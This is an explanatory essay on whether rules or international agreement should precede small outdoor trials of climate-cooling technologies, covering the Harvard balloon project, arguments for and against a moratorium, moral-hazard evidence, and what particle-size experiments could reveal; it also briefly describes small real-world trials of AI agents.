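# Must Rules Come Before Small Real-World Trials of Powerful Technologies?

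## What is a small real-world trial, and what would it mean for rules to come first?

A small real-world trial tests a technology outside the laboratory and is expected to have negligible direct effects, physical or economic, beyond the test site or the computer systems under test. Most such trials attract no attention, except when the technology could one day affect everyone, such as methods of cooling the climate or AI systems that act in the world through software. Scientists, governments and campaigners disagree about whether even tiny trials of such technologies should wait until countries have agreed on rules for them.

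Researchers at Harvard University proposed the best-known example in 2014. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory that led the project, planned to send a balloon about 20 km up and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of fine particles, most likely calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk and limestone. The group said this was very little compared with what aircraft, rockets and ordinary research balloons routinely leave in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. It also considered releasing sulphate, in a smaller amount than an airliner emits in one minute of flight. Ships have had a far larger effect. Until recently, their pollution brightened enough low cloud to offset 3 to 5 per cent of the warming from greenhouse gases, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament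 on methods of reflecting sunlight.

The Harvard plan nevertheless met opposition, and the team abandoned it in March 2024, ten years after proposing it, without releasing anything. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, rates the environmental risk of the field experiments so far as extremely low, but lists several that researchers cancelled or halted after objections. The objections mostly concern what a trial might lead to and who approved it.

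### From the laboratory to deployment

A laboratory test keeps the material or software in a closed space, such as a cloud chamber or a copy of a computer network with no connection to the outside. A small trial takes place outside such a space, but its effects should stay negligible beyond the site. A large trial is still done to learn, but its effects would reach other people or countries. Deployment means using the technology for its intended effect, such as cooling the planet, storing carbon or getting work done.

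For climate cooling, *Governance of solar radiation modification research* (2026), from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), gives the amount of material released at these steps. Small outdoor experiments release between one kilogram and one ton, or none at all, and intermediate ones release up to 1,000 tonnes. The Royal Society associates 1°C of cooling with 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year, so even the largest intermediate experiment would release no more than one eight-thousandth of that annual amount.

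In practice the borders blur, because weight is a poor guide to effect. A hundred tons of salt sprayed at sea level would not have the same effect as a hundred tons of sulphur dioxide released at 20 km. In 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, and expected to use somewhat less than 100 tons a year. By weight alone that could fall in POST's intermediate range. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, nevertheless counts it as a small outdoor experiment and reports that independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

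Intent does not settle what counts as a small trial either. The US company Make Sunsets launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. Its releases came to about 0.1 tonnes by 2025, according to *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026). That is the size of a small trial, but the purpose is deployment, since customers are paying for cooling. By contrast, scientists completed a ship-borne experiment over the eastern Pacific in 2011, using a smoke generator to see how clouds respond to added particles. They wanted to understand clouds for their own sake, but the results also bear on cloud brightening. The Royal Society concludes that such differences of motive complicate any attempt to govern trials by their intent.

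The Keutsch Group tried to use its choice of equipment to distinguish its project from deployment. It called the project an experiment, not a test, and chose a balloon partly because any deployment would probably use aircraft. This does separate the hardware, but data on which particle avoids damaging the ozone layer would still help anyone who later planned a deployment.

A trial large enough to show how the climate responds would itself change the climate. Erbach notes that researchers may be unable to assess the full effects of large-scale use before it happens, and that even then they would struggle to separate those effects from natural variability. He also mentions a proposal to run outdoor research in stages, like clinical trials of medicines. The comparison holds for the early stages but weakens later because, unlike a drug trial, a trial on the whole Earth would have no control group.

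### How the technologies work

Two of the technologies at issue reflect sunlight. Researchers measure their effect as radiative forcing, which is a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). The Royal Society estimates that the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since pre-industrial times exerts a forcing of about 2.3 W/m². Over a 20-square-metre living room, that is 46 watts, roughly the power of one old-fashioned light bulb left on day and night. Reflecting methods aim to produce a forcing in the opposite direction, but a few kilograms of particles produce no measurable forcing.

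Stratospheric aerosol injection would put fine particles, or gases that turn into particles, high in the atmosphere to scatter some sunlight back to space, as volcanoes do. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and, as Erbach recounts, cooled the planet by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. The particles mix around the globe, so no country could cool only itself. They also fall out within one to three years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped, the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two. A small trial tests one part of this process. The Harvard balloon was designed with propellers whose wake would stir a body of air about 1 km long and 100 metres across. The team would release particles there and steer the balloon back through them, for more than 24 hours if all went well, to measure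 how the particles behaved and how they affected the air's chemistry.

In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray fine sea salt into clouds in the lowest kilometre or so of the atmosphere. Cloud droplets form around tiny particles, so adding salt creates more and smaller droplets, which together reflect more sunlight. The salt stays up for only about ten days, so the spraying has to continue and the direct effect is local. The Royal Society cites model estimates that about 1°C of global cooling would take 7.5 to 50 million tonnes of salt a year. The Alameda team was only studying whether its sprayers made particles of the right size and how these spread. At the Great Barrier Reef, Australian researchers have sprayed from ships since March 2020 to find out whether brighter clouds could protect coral from heat. The Royal Society thinks that spraying on this scale cannot yet show whether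 they could, because there are too many uncertain steps between spraying the salt and protecting the coral.

Ocean fertilisation adds iron or another scarce nutrient to the sea so that plankton, microscopic drifting organisms, multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Some of the dead plankton sinks and carries its carbon into deep water. *Marine geoengineering*, an overview from the IMO, the UN shipping agency, lists disrupted food webs and harmful algal blooms among the risks. In a typical small trial, a research ship releases dissolved iron across a patch of open sea and tracks the resulting plankton bloom for some weeks. Such a trial produces the intended effect on a small scale, so its impact is closer than a balloon flight's to the limit of what could be called "negligible".

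In ocean alkalinity enhancement, lime or ground rock converts carbon dioxide dissolved in the water into bicarbonate, which allows the water to absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. Possible side effects include local changes in acidity and trace metals. Talati describes a trial in which researchers put thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into Florida's Apalachicola estuary. She cites it as one of many kinds of environmental research that scientists conduct safely at scales similar to or larger than those of the proposed solar experiments.

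An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. It is usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and writes out a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or a person stops it. In a laboratory test, the tools connect only to a sealed-off copy of the real systems. In a small trial, they connect to the real systems within tight limits. For example, an agent might handle refunds for a few dozen customers of one shop, under a spending cap, with staff able to reverse its decisions. An agent trial has no measure of size equivalent to the weight of chalk released in an experiment, because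 a program with a working internet connection can reach systems that nobody meant to include, while two kilograms of chalk can only disperse. Whether the expected effect is negligible therefore depends on how well the limits hold.

### What "rules first" can mean

People who want rules first may want very different rules. At the weakest, researchers write their own code and promise to follow it. In 2009 a group of academics drew up the Oxford Principles for geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. The principles call for regulation of geoengineering as a public good, public participation, open publication, independent assessment of impacts, and "governance before deployment". That last phrase doesn't specify what should happen before a trial. Harvard went further in 2019 and set up an independent committee to advise on its balloon experiment. The Royal Society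 complains that such arrangements differ from project to project and include no way to hold anyone to account.

A funder's conditions have more force, because the money depends on them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling. Its five outdoor projects may proceed only if they meet its requirements on safety, ethics, environmental responsibility and community engagement, and an independent committee oversees them. But ARIA controls only the work it pays for. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from private investors in 2025, and no funder holds it to similar requirements.

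A national permit requirement applies to everyone within a country's territory, whoever funds the experiment. Governments use this power differently. UK environmental permitting law may apply to an outdoor experiment, US federal law requires operators to report weather modification, and four US states have banned solar geoengineering experiments. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without authorisation.

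None of these amounts to prior agreement, meaning a rule that several governments accept before the first trial. The mildest version is a shared code without legal force. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties against dumping waste at sea, decided in 2008 that they should allow ocean fertilisation only as legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for judging which projects qualify. Also in 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until an adequate scientific basis exists, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings. Erbach calls this a de facto moratorium (a suspension until a date or condition is met) on outdoor work. The Keutsch Group thought the same text did not prevent its release, which it said would not affect biodiversity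 at all. Such disagreements remain unresolved when a shared code has no body to interpret it.

The strongest form of rule is a treaty that binds governments. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make their restrictions on ocean fertilisation legally binding, but by 2025 nine countries had accepted it and it had not taken effect. The amendment would still allow legitimate research under a national permit, so a rule can be strong in law and fairly lenient in content. Mexico's announced ban, by contrast, applies in only one country but covers all experiments. Any of these forms of rule, from a company's own policy to a treaty, could in principle apply to AI agents, though Talati, writing at the end of 2025, saw no shared global framework for AI.

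### Who objects to which step

Much of the apparent disagreement over climate cooling comes from people using "ban" and "moratorium" for different steps. Erbach and the Royal Society report the positions below.

| Who | Small outdoor trial | Large trial | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Overshoot Commission (former senior politicians) | Allow | Suspend if it risks significant harm across borders | Suspend |
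| European Commission's chief scientific advisers | Allow | Suspend | Suspend |
| Scientists campaigning for a non-use agreement | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| German Environment Agency | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| French Academy of Sciences | Oppose, with other research on these methods | Oppose | Ban |

All five oppose deployment now, but they disagree about the small trial. A headline about experts demanding a moratorium could therefore refer to people who would have allowed the Harvard balloon flight or to people who would have stopped it. Another group cares more about sequence than about prohibition. The US National Academies proposed in 2021 that research and its rules should develop together, with periodic reassessment. Research would not have to wait for a finished agreement, but it would not go ahead without one in prospect.

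### Need, trigger and veto

Three questions remain, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether a small trial needs new rules beforehand or whether the ordinary ones on safety, pollution and research ethics are enough. If it does need new rules, the second question is what the trigger should be, meaning the fact about a trial that makes prior approval or agreement necessary. The trigger could be a numerical threshold, for example for tonnes released or change in radiative forcing, or it could be the purpose of the work or the kind of organisation behind it. The third question is who can block a trial. Someone could want a binding treaty with a threshold so high that every trial described above would fall below it. Someone else could reject any treaty and still want the people living near a site to have a veto.

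Local people and institutions already have some of that power. The city council stopped the Alameda spraying. Opposition from Indigenous Sami leaders and advice from Harvard's own committee ended plans for a 2021 test flight in Sweden, which would have tested the balloon equipment without releasing particles. An international agreement would move part of this power to national governments. Where those governments decide by consensus, the most reluctant one could block a trial. In 2024, the UN Environment Assembly could not reach consensus even on a Swiss-led proposal for an expert group on the subject.

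## Why ask for an agreement before a trial that does no physical harm?

The people behind the best-known calls to wait accept that a small trial would do little or no physical harm. In September 2013, eight researchers at the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam asked fellow scientists not to test solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) outdoors yet. In *Field tests of solar climate engineering*, Schäfer, Irvine and colleagues (2013) were less concerned about the limited physical risks of such tests than about public trust and relations between countries.

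They were responding to several recent proposals for field tests, including one by Edward Parson, a scholar of climate law, and David Keith, a scientist who wanted to run such tests himself. Parson and Keith proposed letting the smallest experiments go ahead under existing regulations, with a public registry, and suspending the largest. Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, attacked the same plan that month in *Geoengineering* (Hamilton 2013). He held that governance should come before research of this kind. Opponents of the Harvard balloon were still using versions of these arguments in 2021.

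### Timing and trust

Schäfer and colleagues argued mainly that field trials were premature. Nobody urgently needed the results, because scientists could still learn a great deal from models, laboratory work and imperfect natural analogues such as volcanic eruptions. A team that went outdoors anyway would risk polarising a young and heated debate for little gain. If the public did not trust the arrangements behind a trial, even a harmless one could provoke a regulatory backlash that might also restrict ordinary atmospheric experiments.

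They thought national rules would not be enough, because there is no such thing as a local climate and every country has an interest in these methods from the start. They contrasted this with early genetic engineering, where US scientists had managed to regulate themselves because people saw the risks as technical problems that experts could handle.

Their demand was fairly mild. They wanted researchers to hold back voluntarily until someone had clearly shown that field tests were necessary and until governments had an international code of conduct, or similar cooperation, in place. They did not ask for a treaty, and they saw a good chance of progress within a few years because governments had already made decisions on geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity and on ocean fertilisation under the London treaties.

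That forecast now looks too hopeful. In 2024 governments could not agree even on an expert group, let alone a code of conduct, so a pause that seemed short in 2013 would by now have lasted thirteen years. Someone who thinks only an agreement can make a trial legitimate could accept that delay. But Schäfer and colleagues presented restraint as a precaution with little downside, which becomes less true the longer it lasts.

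Long, Loy and Morgan (2015) made the opposite judgement about urgency in *Start research on climate engineering*. They expected that it would take decades to understand any cooling method well. By then, they thought, governments or companies facing severe climate damage might try such methods anyway, and ignorance of the side effects could be dangerous.

Early cases partly support the Potsdam group's concern about backlash. A British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned to spray only water from a hose hanging from a tethered balloon. Long and colleagues recount that it failed to win public support, ran into a conflict of interest over a patent application, and never flew. They blame the design as well as the politics, because the hose would have hung too low for researchers to learn much about delivering particles to the stratosphere. The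 backlash ended the project but did not spread to the rest of atmospheric science. Mexico's announced ban came much closer to what the Potsdam group feared, but a company had provoked it. The Mexican case doesn't show whether a scientific trial with careful consultation would have provoked a milder response.

### Control is easiest when knowledge is scarcest

The argument for acting early draws on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) explains that a technology's final form is nearly impossible to know in its early stages, but that once people use it widely and its effects are clearer, it is often too late to build in desirable features without major disruption.

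Stratospheric aerosol injection would be an extreme case. A government could easily rule it out today, because no one has built the aircraft or come to depend on the cooling, but would know little about the method's side effects. After thirty years of spraying, governments would know much more but could hardly stop, because the masked warming would come back quickly. Rayner and colleagues call this technical lock-in. They contrast it with machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, which an operator could switch off. The lock-in there would be social, because owners who had invested heavily in the plants would want to keep them running.

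Each side of the debate can use half of the dilemma, which describes a trade-off but doesn't settle where the balance should lie. Hamilton relies on the half about control, noting that society can influence a technology's direction more easily before a research community and its backers have a stake in it. Supporters of trials can reply that early control is of little use if nobody knows what to control.

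Rayner and colleagues think governments can at least partly escape it. They list features that tend to make a technology hard to reverse: high capital costs, long lead times, inflated claims about performance, and uncontrolled release into the environment. Governments can check for these early without having to predict the technology's final form. A single balloon flight scores low on most of these features, whereas a fleet of specially built aircraft would score high.

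They would then divide research into stages, with a gate before each one. Before moving from computer simulation to the laboratory, or from there to an outdoor experiment, researchers would write a protocol showing how they meet each of the Oxford Principles. A competent outsider would question them on it and could withhold approval. A gate of this kind led to SPICE being postponed so that the team could consult more people. The project later ended for other reasons.

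Rayner and colleagues say that the fifth principle, "governance before deployment", covers the step from research to deployment. It would apply to an experiment so large and long that it amounted to deployment, but it does not call for an international agreement before a small trial.

The second principle asks researchers, wherever possible, to notify and consult the people affected by their work and ideally to obtain their consent in advance. It adds that changing the planet's reflectivity with stratospheric aerosols will likely require global agreement. A strict reading might apply this even to a balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk. Rayner and colleagues apply the principle more loosely. They would let university ethics committees review computer models, and funding bodies or independent panels review outdoor experiments. Representatives of other countries would join the review only if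 an experiment could have effects across borders. They deliberately leave open whether any group should be able to veto a field test.

### How harmless trials could add up

A system of gates works only if someone is still willing to refuse at the later ones, and Hamilton doubts that anyone would be. He fears lock-in, where research gathers so much momentum that it becomes hard to stop. Scientists build careers on it, companies see a market, and some politicians find it convenient. Once these groups have a stake in the research, he argues, they may play down or suppress evidence of danger.

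He links this to a second risk, known as moral hazard. If research makes geoengineering look like a normal response to climate change, political leaders may choose it as the easier option and do less to cut emissions. In support, he notes that some politicians who reject climate science and have campaigned against emission cuts already favour geoengineering.

Hamilton's most useful point against Parson and Keith is that both risks could build up across many projects. Their plan would compare each experiment with a threshold for its physical effect. A handful of experiments could all fall below that threshold and together still change the political environment. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would still limit only physical effects.

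His conclusion goes much further than the Potsdam letter. He holds that scientists are not entitled to do this research at all without the means to control its deployment. A code of conduct for small trials would not meet that condition, since it would not cover what a government might do with the results twenty years later.

Parson returned to these arguments in 2021, in Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*. He considers the concerns valid, but points out that all the harms depend on bad political decisions later on. Nobody can prove that such decisions could never happen, so he says the relevant question is how much more likely research makes them. Research and planning could show how serious these risks are and how to limit them, he adds, but opponents consider that same research the source of the risk, so no evidence could change their position.

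The trap is real for opponents who reject all research on these methods. Hamilton does not, and his objection about many small trials stands even if one accepts everything else Parson says. To meet it, someone would have to review a whole research programme as well as its separate experiments. Parson supports something close to this, with fixed break-points at which a programme stops for reassessment and may face tighter limits or closure. Whether that answers Hamilton depends on who does the reassessing. A panel whose members' next grants depended on the outcome would be the constituency he warns about. An independent panel could meet his objection, and it would not need to be international.

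There is some evidence of the interests that Hamilton expected. *Exploring global climate intervention experiments* (2025), a study of 20 trial sites for carbon removal and solar methods, describes these sites as attracting pioneering firms, climate finance and patents. This fits the lock-in argument, but it does not show whether the trials or the interests came first, since a technology that already interests investors is also more likely to get a trial. Private money can also arrive without a successful public trial. Stardust Solutions, for example, found its investors in the year after Harvard gave up on its balloon trial.

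### The non-use proposal

For some scholars, no set of rules would make trials acceptable. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Geoengineering*, argue that the current international political system cannot govern planetary-scale cooling in an inclusive and just way. They propose an International Non-Use Agreement, and an open letter asks governments to sign up to five commitments. As the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign sets them out, governments would

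- stop their national funding agencies from supporting the development of these technologies,
- ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction,
- refuse patents on the technologies, including supporting ones such as refitted aircraft,
- not deploy the technologies if others develop them, and
- oppose making solar geoengineering a policy option in international institutions, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

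The agreement would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research as such, according to the text of the letter in the University of Sydney's *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering*.

The ban covers experiments of any size, so it would apply to one kilogram of chalk as well as a thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide. That makes sense only as part of a larger argument. The problem of governing fairly arises because a full programme would set the temperature for everyone, which a small trial would not do. Banning the trial because the programme is ungovernable therefore requires a further premise, either that the trial makes the programme more likely or that research does damage in the meantime. The campaign's founders assert the second in Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*, saying that research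 on solar geoengineering would "delay and derail" current climate policies. Parson identifies another route to the same conclusion: people who are certain that deployment could never be justified have no reason to want the research.

Even supporters disagree about how permanent the ban should be. One signatory, writing in Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, would rather treat the call as a moratorium and suggests the London rules on ocean fertilisation as a model. Read that way, the non-use campaign comes close to the Potsdam group's 2013 position. The signatory also says they might change their mind in response to well-governed research that gives poorer countries and indigenous peoples a say. The text of the five commitments, however, includes no condition under which outdoor experiments could begin.

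A ban on cooling spares governments the hardest question in regulating it, which is how much cooling to aim for and who decides. Each country can also adopt most of the five commitments on its own territory without waiting for others. Both points weaken the common objection that governments too divided to regulate cooling fairly are also too divided to ban it. However, the countries most inclined to deploy cooling have the least reason to join.

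### Developing rules and trials together

Long, Loy and Morgan reject a moratorium that would halt research until an international regime exists. Jane Long is a former associate director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frank Loy is a former senior US diplomat, and Granger Morgan is at Carnegie Mellon University. They say governance and experimentation must "co-evolve". They warn that a ban would drive research underground and towards private money, or leave researchers to do the same experiments with no more than the usual oversight.

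They argue that nobody can write good rules for an activity that nobody has carried out. They would start with one brief outdoor experiment that carries no significant risk and is worth doing for its science. The researchers would openly call it climate engineering, because disguising it as ordinary cloud physics would lose the public's trust and teach them nothing about how to govern climate engineering. Before starting, they would seek advice from a broad range of people, as a rehearsal for a future government advisory body. Afterwards, they would assess the results and decide whether to continue. Public funds would pay for the work, and a second team might check it for errors and bias.

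Small joint experiments are expected to bring diplomatic as well as scientific benefits. Countries that had run them and argued over the rules would find it easier to agree on a risky experiment if anyone proposed one. The Potsdam group had instead hoped that governments would first agree on a code and then allow trials under it.

Andy Parker, then at Harvard, argued against a moratorium in lecture slides called *Shall we take this outside?*. He thought it unfeasible because solar experiments are indistinguishable from other atmospheric research and no institution clearly has the job of imposing or enforcing a moratorium. He thought it undesirable because safe experiments inform decisions about riskier ones and give regulators practice. He also thought it a poor way to manage risk because it would give researchers a reason to hide their purpose. He suggested that anyone worried about small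 trials leading to large ones should suspend the large ones.

The 2011 ship experiment on clouds gives some support to his objection about purpose. His claim that the Convention on Biological Diversity had already approved small outdoor research is disputed. Long and colleagues read the Convention's 2010 decision the same way, but others think it rules such work out.

Parker warned on one slide that opposing a moratorium is not the same as opposing rules from above. In a later article, *Governing solar geoengineering research as it leaves the laboratory* (Parker, 2014), he called "governance before research" a desirable goal but concluded that delaying experiments would probably be an ineffective and counterproductive way to reach it. He and the Potsdam group both wanted governments to agree on standards soon, but they disagreed about what researchers should do in the meantime.

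Parson and Keith had a different reason for wanting an early compromise. They thought that reckless projects by adventurers who ignored all rules helped the people who wanted to prohibit this research, and that the threat of a broad ban led both adventurers and serious scientists to look for ways around oversight. Hamilton replied that hardly anyone held either extreme. Even the ETC Group, the campaigning organisation most active on the issue, accepted some research under the right regulation, and he could think of only one adventurer, the ocean-fertilisation entrepreneur Russ George.

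Hamilton may have been right about 2013, but both positions have since gained real supporters. The non-use campaign wants governments to ban outdoor experiments, and Make Sunsets sells cooling credits. Mexico's ban fits the sequence Parson and Keith described, since it would also stop university scientists.

The weakness of developing rules and trials together is that the people who run the first trials get to shape the rules. The signatory of the non-use letter makes this complaint about the US National Academies' 2021 report, saying that it put research budgets and programmes ahead of public deliberation and international engagement. Parson makes the opposite complaint, that if binding international rules must come first and consultative bodies can prohibit individual experiments, the delay and cost amount to a prohibition. Both complaints are about sequence, and a trial with outside reviewers,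 a right to refuse and a fixed date for reassessment would partly address both. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks that only governments acting together can give permission.

### Does a small trial lead to deployment?

Much of the case for waiting depends on a slippery-slope argument. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) describes one version, in which outdoor research on stratospheric aerosols would create enough momentum towards full-scale deployment to override moral and other objections.

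Testing the claim requires separating inertia from learning. Following a successful small trial with a larger one may be a reasonable response to good results. Inertia would be clearer if a technology moved towards deployment after its trials had gone badly, because money and careers now depended on it. Researchers could look for this by tracking funding, patents, staff and lobbying before and after a set of first trials, and by comparing technologies that had early trials with similar ones that did not. They would still have to allow for the fact that promising technologies attract both trials and later investment.

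None of the writers in this dispute offers such a comparison. Hamilton cites the history of genetic modification, nanotechnology and stem-cell research to show that political and social risks often matter more than physical ones, but he does not trace any of these technologies from a small trial to unjustified use. On the other side, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker favour research. Their article *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, which the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* published in 2021, examines two cases, both of which support their view.

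The better example is ocean iron fertilisation. In 1988 its proponents presented it as a possible answer to global warming. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on how well it stores carbon and raised concerns about side effects. Policy reports became less favourable to the idea, and funders turned to other methods of carbon removal. Bodansky and Parker cite a study in which fewer than 10 per cent of the experts who support using a mix of removal methods would include this one. They suggest that without the experiments, exaggerated claims for it might have survived until a desperate government acted on them.

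This is good evidence that trials do not always lead to deployment. It is weaker evidence about what happens after trials when no rules exist, because the London restrictions dated from 2008. The disappointing results and the restrictions both discouraged deployment, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

Their other case is Britain in the 2010s. After the Royal Society recommended £100 million for geoengineering research in 2009, the government funded three solar projects. These ended in 2014 without renewal, and by 2021 national emissions were more than 30 per cent below their 2009 level. Bodansky and Parker concede that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research. SPICE also never carried out its outdoor test, so Britain's experience provides little evidence about the effect of outdoor trials. And Britain has since returned to the subject through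 ARIA's current programme. More research is not deployment, and a restart after a gap of years hardly suggests unstoppable momentum, but Britain is no longer an example of interest simply fading away.

There is no good evidence that small trials of climate technologies lead to unjustified deployment, and in one substantial case, the iron experiments, trials reduced interest. Someone who worries about a slippery slope can fairly reply that stratospheric aerosol injection has had too few trials to show whether they build momentum toward deployment. A trial might also succeed, in which case the iron experiments would be a poor guide.

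### Does research weaken support for cutting emissions?

Researchers have tested moral hazard far more than the slippery slope, mostly through experiments on public opinion. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) divided 2,509 US residents into four groups. One group read a message about cutting emissions, one read a balanced description of stratospheric aerosol injection, one read both, and one read neither. Everyone then rated a range of climate policies, such as a carbon tax. The description of aerosol injection had no detectable effect on average support for these policies, but it made people more likely to think that a failure to cut emissions now would force the use of unproven and harmful technologies later.

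Larger studies and studies with money at stake found similar results. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. Talking about geoengineering made little difference to whether people supported a large US environmental charity, except when the messengers or the framing were extreme. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,284 Americans and real payments, which Antoan and colleagues list among the studies that found no significant effect. However, *Navigating Plan C*, a guide from SRM360, an information service on these methods, mentions a study in which support for emission cuts fell when people read that solar geoengineering was a "great solution" that needed little else. A company selling the technology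 would have an incentive to describe it that way.

The more serious objection is that voters may be the wrong people to study. In an online discussion of the 2025 experiment, Olaf Corry argued that elites would largely decide such matters, and that oil companies, investors and governments could use the prospect of cheap cooling to justify delay whatever the public thought. Douglas MacMartin, who supports research, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to government policy, citing US gun control. But he doubted that people would see aerosol injection as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because they have airbags. Wagner co-wrote the Facebook study, yet in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* he calls the crowding-out of emission cuts "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it.

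Evidence about firms and governments is much thinner. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) uses an economic model. In its main scenario, the expectation that some country will eventually deploy solar geoengineering raises the present value of fossil-fuel-intensive firms by 6.5 per cent. It also lowers the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from each additional unit of emissions, by about 3.4 per cent, which justifies a lower carbon tax. The effect is much larger if deployment comes earlier.

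These numbers come from a calibrated model, not from observed markets or laws. The lower tax is the best policy in that model, not the result of politicians giving in to lobbying. In Hartzmark and Shue's main scenario, geoengineering leaves people better off, though this can reverse if a sudden halt is very likely and very damaging. They think such uncertainties make further research more valuable. Still, the model shows how the prospect of cooling could weaken climate policy even if voters' views stay the same.

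Neither the surveys nor the model measures what happens to climate policy after an outdoor trial. In the model, carbon prices fall because of expected future deployment. By that logic, promising trial results would lower the justified carbon tax, and results as discouraging as those from the iron experiments would raise it again.

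## What can a small trial show that models and laboratories cannot?

The case for a small trial depends on what researchers could learn from it that they cannot learn from models, laboratory work or volcanic eruptions. ARIA, the British funder, pays for outdoor experiments only where researchers cannot answer an essential question with models, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

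Whether a trial meets that test depends on what the researchers want to know. A small trial can help answer questions about processes near the release, such as whether particles clump together, how quickly a plume mixes with the surrounding air, or whether salt sprayed from a ship reaches the clouds. It cannot answer questions about the whole climate system, such as how far the planet would cool or what would happen to monsoon rains, however well the researchers design it.

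### The size of the particles

How well stratospheric aerosol injection works depends heavily on how large the particles become. Aircraft would probably release sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into droplets of sulphuric acid over several weeks. Small droplets scatter sunlight well and stay up for a long time. But if the acid collects on existing droplets, or droplets collide and merge, the same amount of sulphur forms fewer, larger droplets, which reflect less sunlight and fall sooner.

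A global climate model cannot follow individual droplets, so it relies on simplified formulas, and the choice of formula affects the results. *Uncertainties of SAI efficiency and impacts* (Tilmes, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of simulations that differ only in how they represent the particles. The more detailed scheme left less material in the stratosphere and put more of it into large particles. Each tonne also became less effective as the injections grew. It takes measurements to settle such a disagreement. Laboratory chambers are of limited help because they can't reproduce a plume that spreads through the stratosphere for weeks. Volcanic eruptions are also an imperfect substitute, because a volcano releases its gas in one burst, while aircraft would keep adding more.

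Smith (2025) calls the size of mature particles the "threshold question" in *Field Experiments*, slides for a conference at the US research institute Resources for the Future. He thinks answering that question would take a plane-load of material. A business jet fitted with tanks would release sulphur dioxide or hydrogen sulphide at 13 to 16 km, around 50° north or south. Balloons, satellites and high-flying aircraft would follow the plume around the globe for weeks while the gas formed particles. Researchers would repeat this over several years with different substances, places and techniques. Smith expects such a payload to have no physical effects anywhere, but he warns that tracking the plume will be hard. The Harvard balloon could have measured early mixing and chemistry in its day or so aloft, but not mature sulphate droplets.

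The most detailed attempt to assess the value of such trials comes from Reflective (2026), a US non-profit that wants them to happen. It funds research on aerosol injection and aims to speed that research up greatly. In January it launched a public database of the main technical uncertainties, and in September it added a roadmap of 45 research activities to reduce them. The roadmap's *Methodology* reports that current model estimates of cooling range from 0.07 to 0.17°C for each million tonnes injected per year, so half a degree of cooling could take about 3 to 7 million tonnes a year.

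Reflective attributes about 40 per cent of this disagreement to particle size. It estimates that an experiment releasing roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per flight could resolve about 60 per cent of the uncertainty about size, and multiplies the two figures to conclude that overall uncertainty would fall by 24 per cent. Even then, if the range shrank evenly from both ends, it would only narrow from 0.07–0.17 to about 0.08–0.16, which is still nearly a factor of two. The 60 per cent estimate comes from varying the settings of a single climate model, and Reflective acknowledges that disagreement between models is not the same as true uncertainty.

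The gain is so modest because a single plane-load goes into clean air, where new droplets have few others to collide with. During deployment, each flight would add gas to a haze left by earlier flights, and much of the acid would collect on droplets already there. How large those droplets would grow is the part of Smith's question that matters most for cooling, and researchers cannot learn this from one plume. To study it, Reflective proposes a second experiment of about 25,000 tonnes in a season, possibly repeated for several years. This would also show how long the particles last and where the winds carry them. Reflective estimates that it would remove at most about two-thirds of the uncertainty in cooling per tonne. If the range again shrank evenly, it would then run from about 0.10 to 0.14. Most of the benefit would therefore come from an experiment 2,500 times larger than the first flight.

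### Why the climate response stays hidden

Even a trial using 25,000 tonnes would reveal nothing about effects on rainfall or regional temperature, because weather and climate naturally vary so much. Researchers describe this as a problem of signal and noise, where the signal is the change caused by the trial and the noise is the variation that would have happened anyway.

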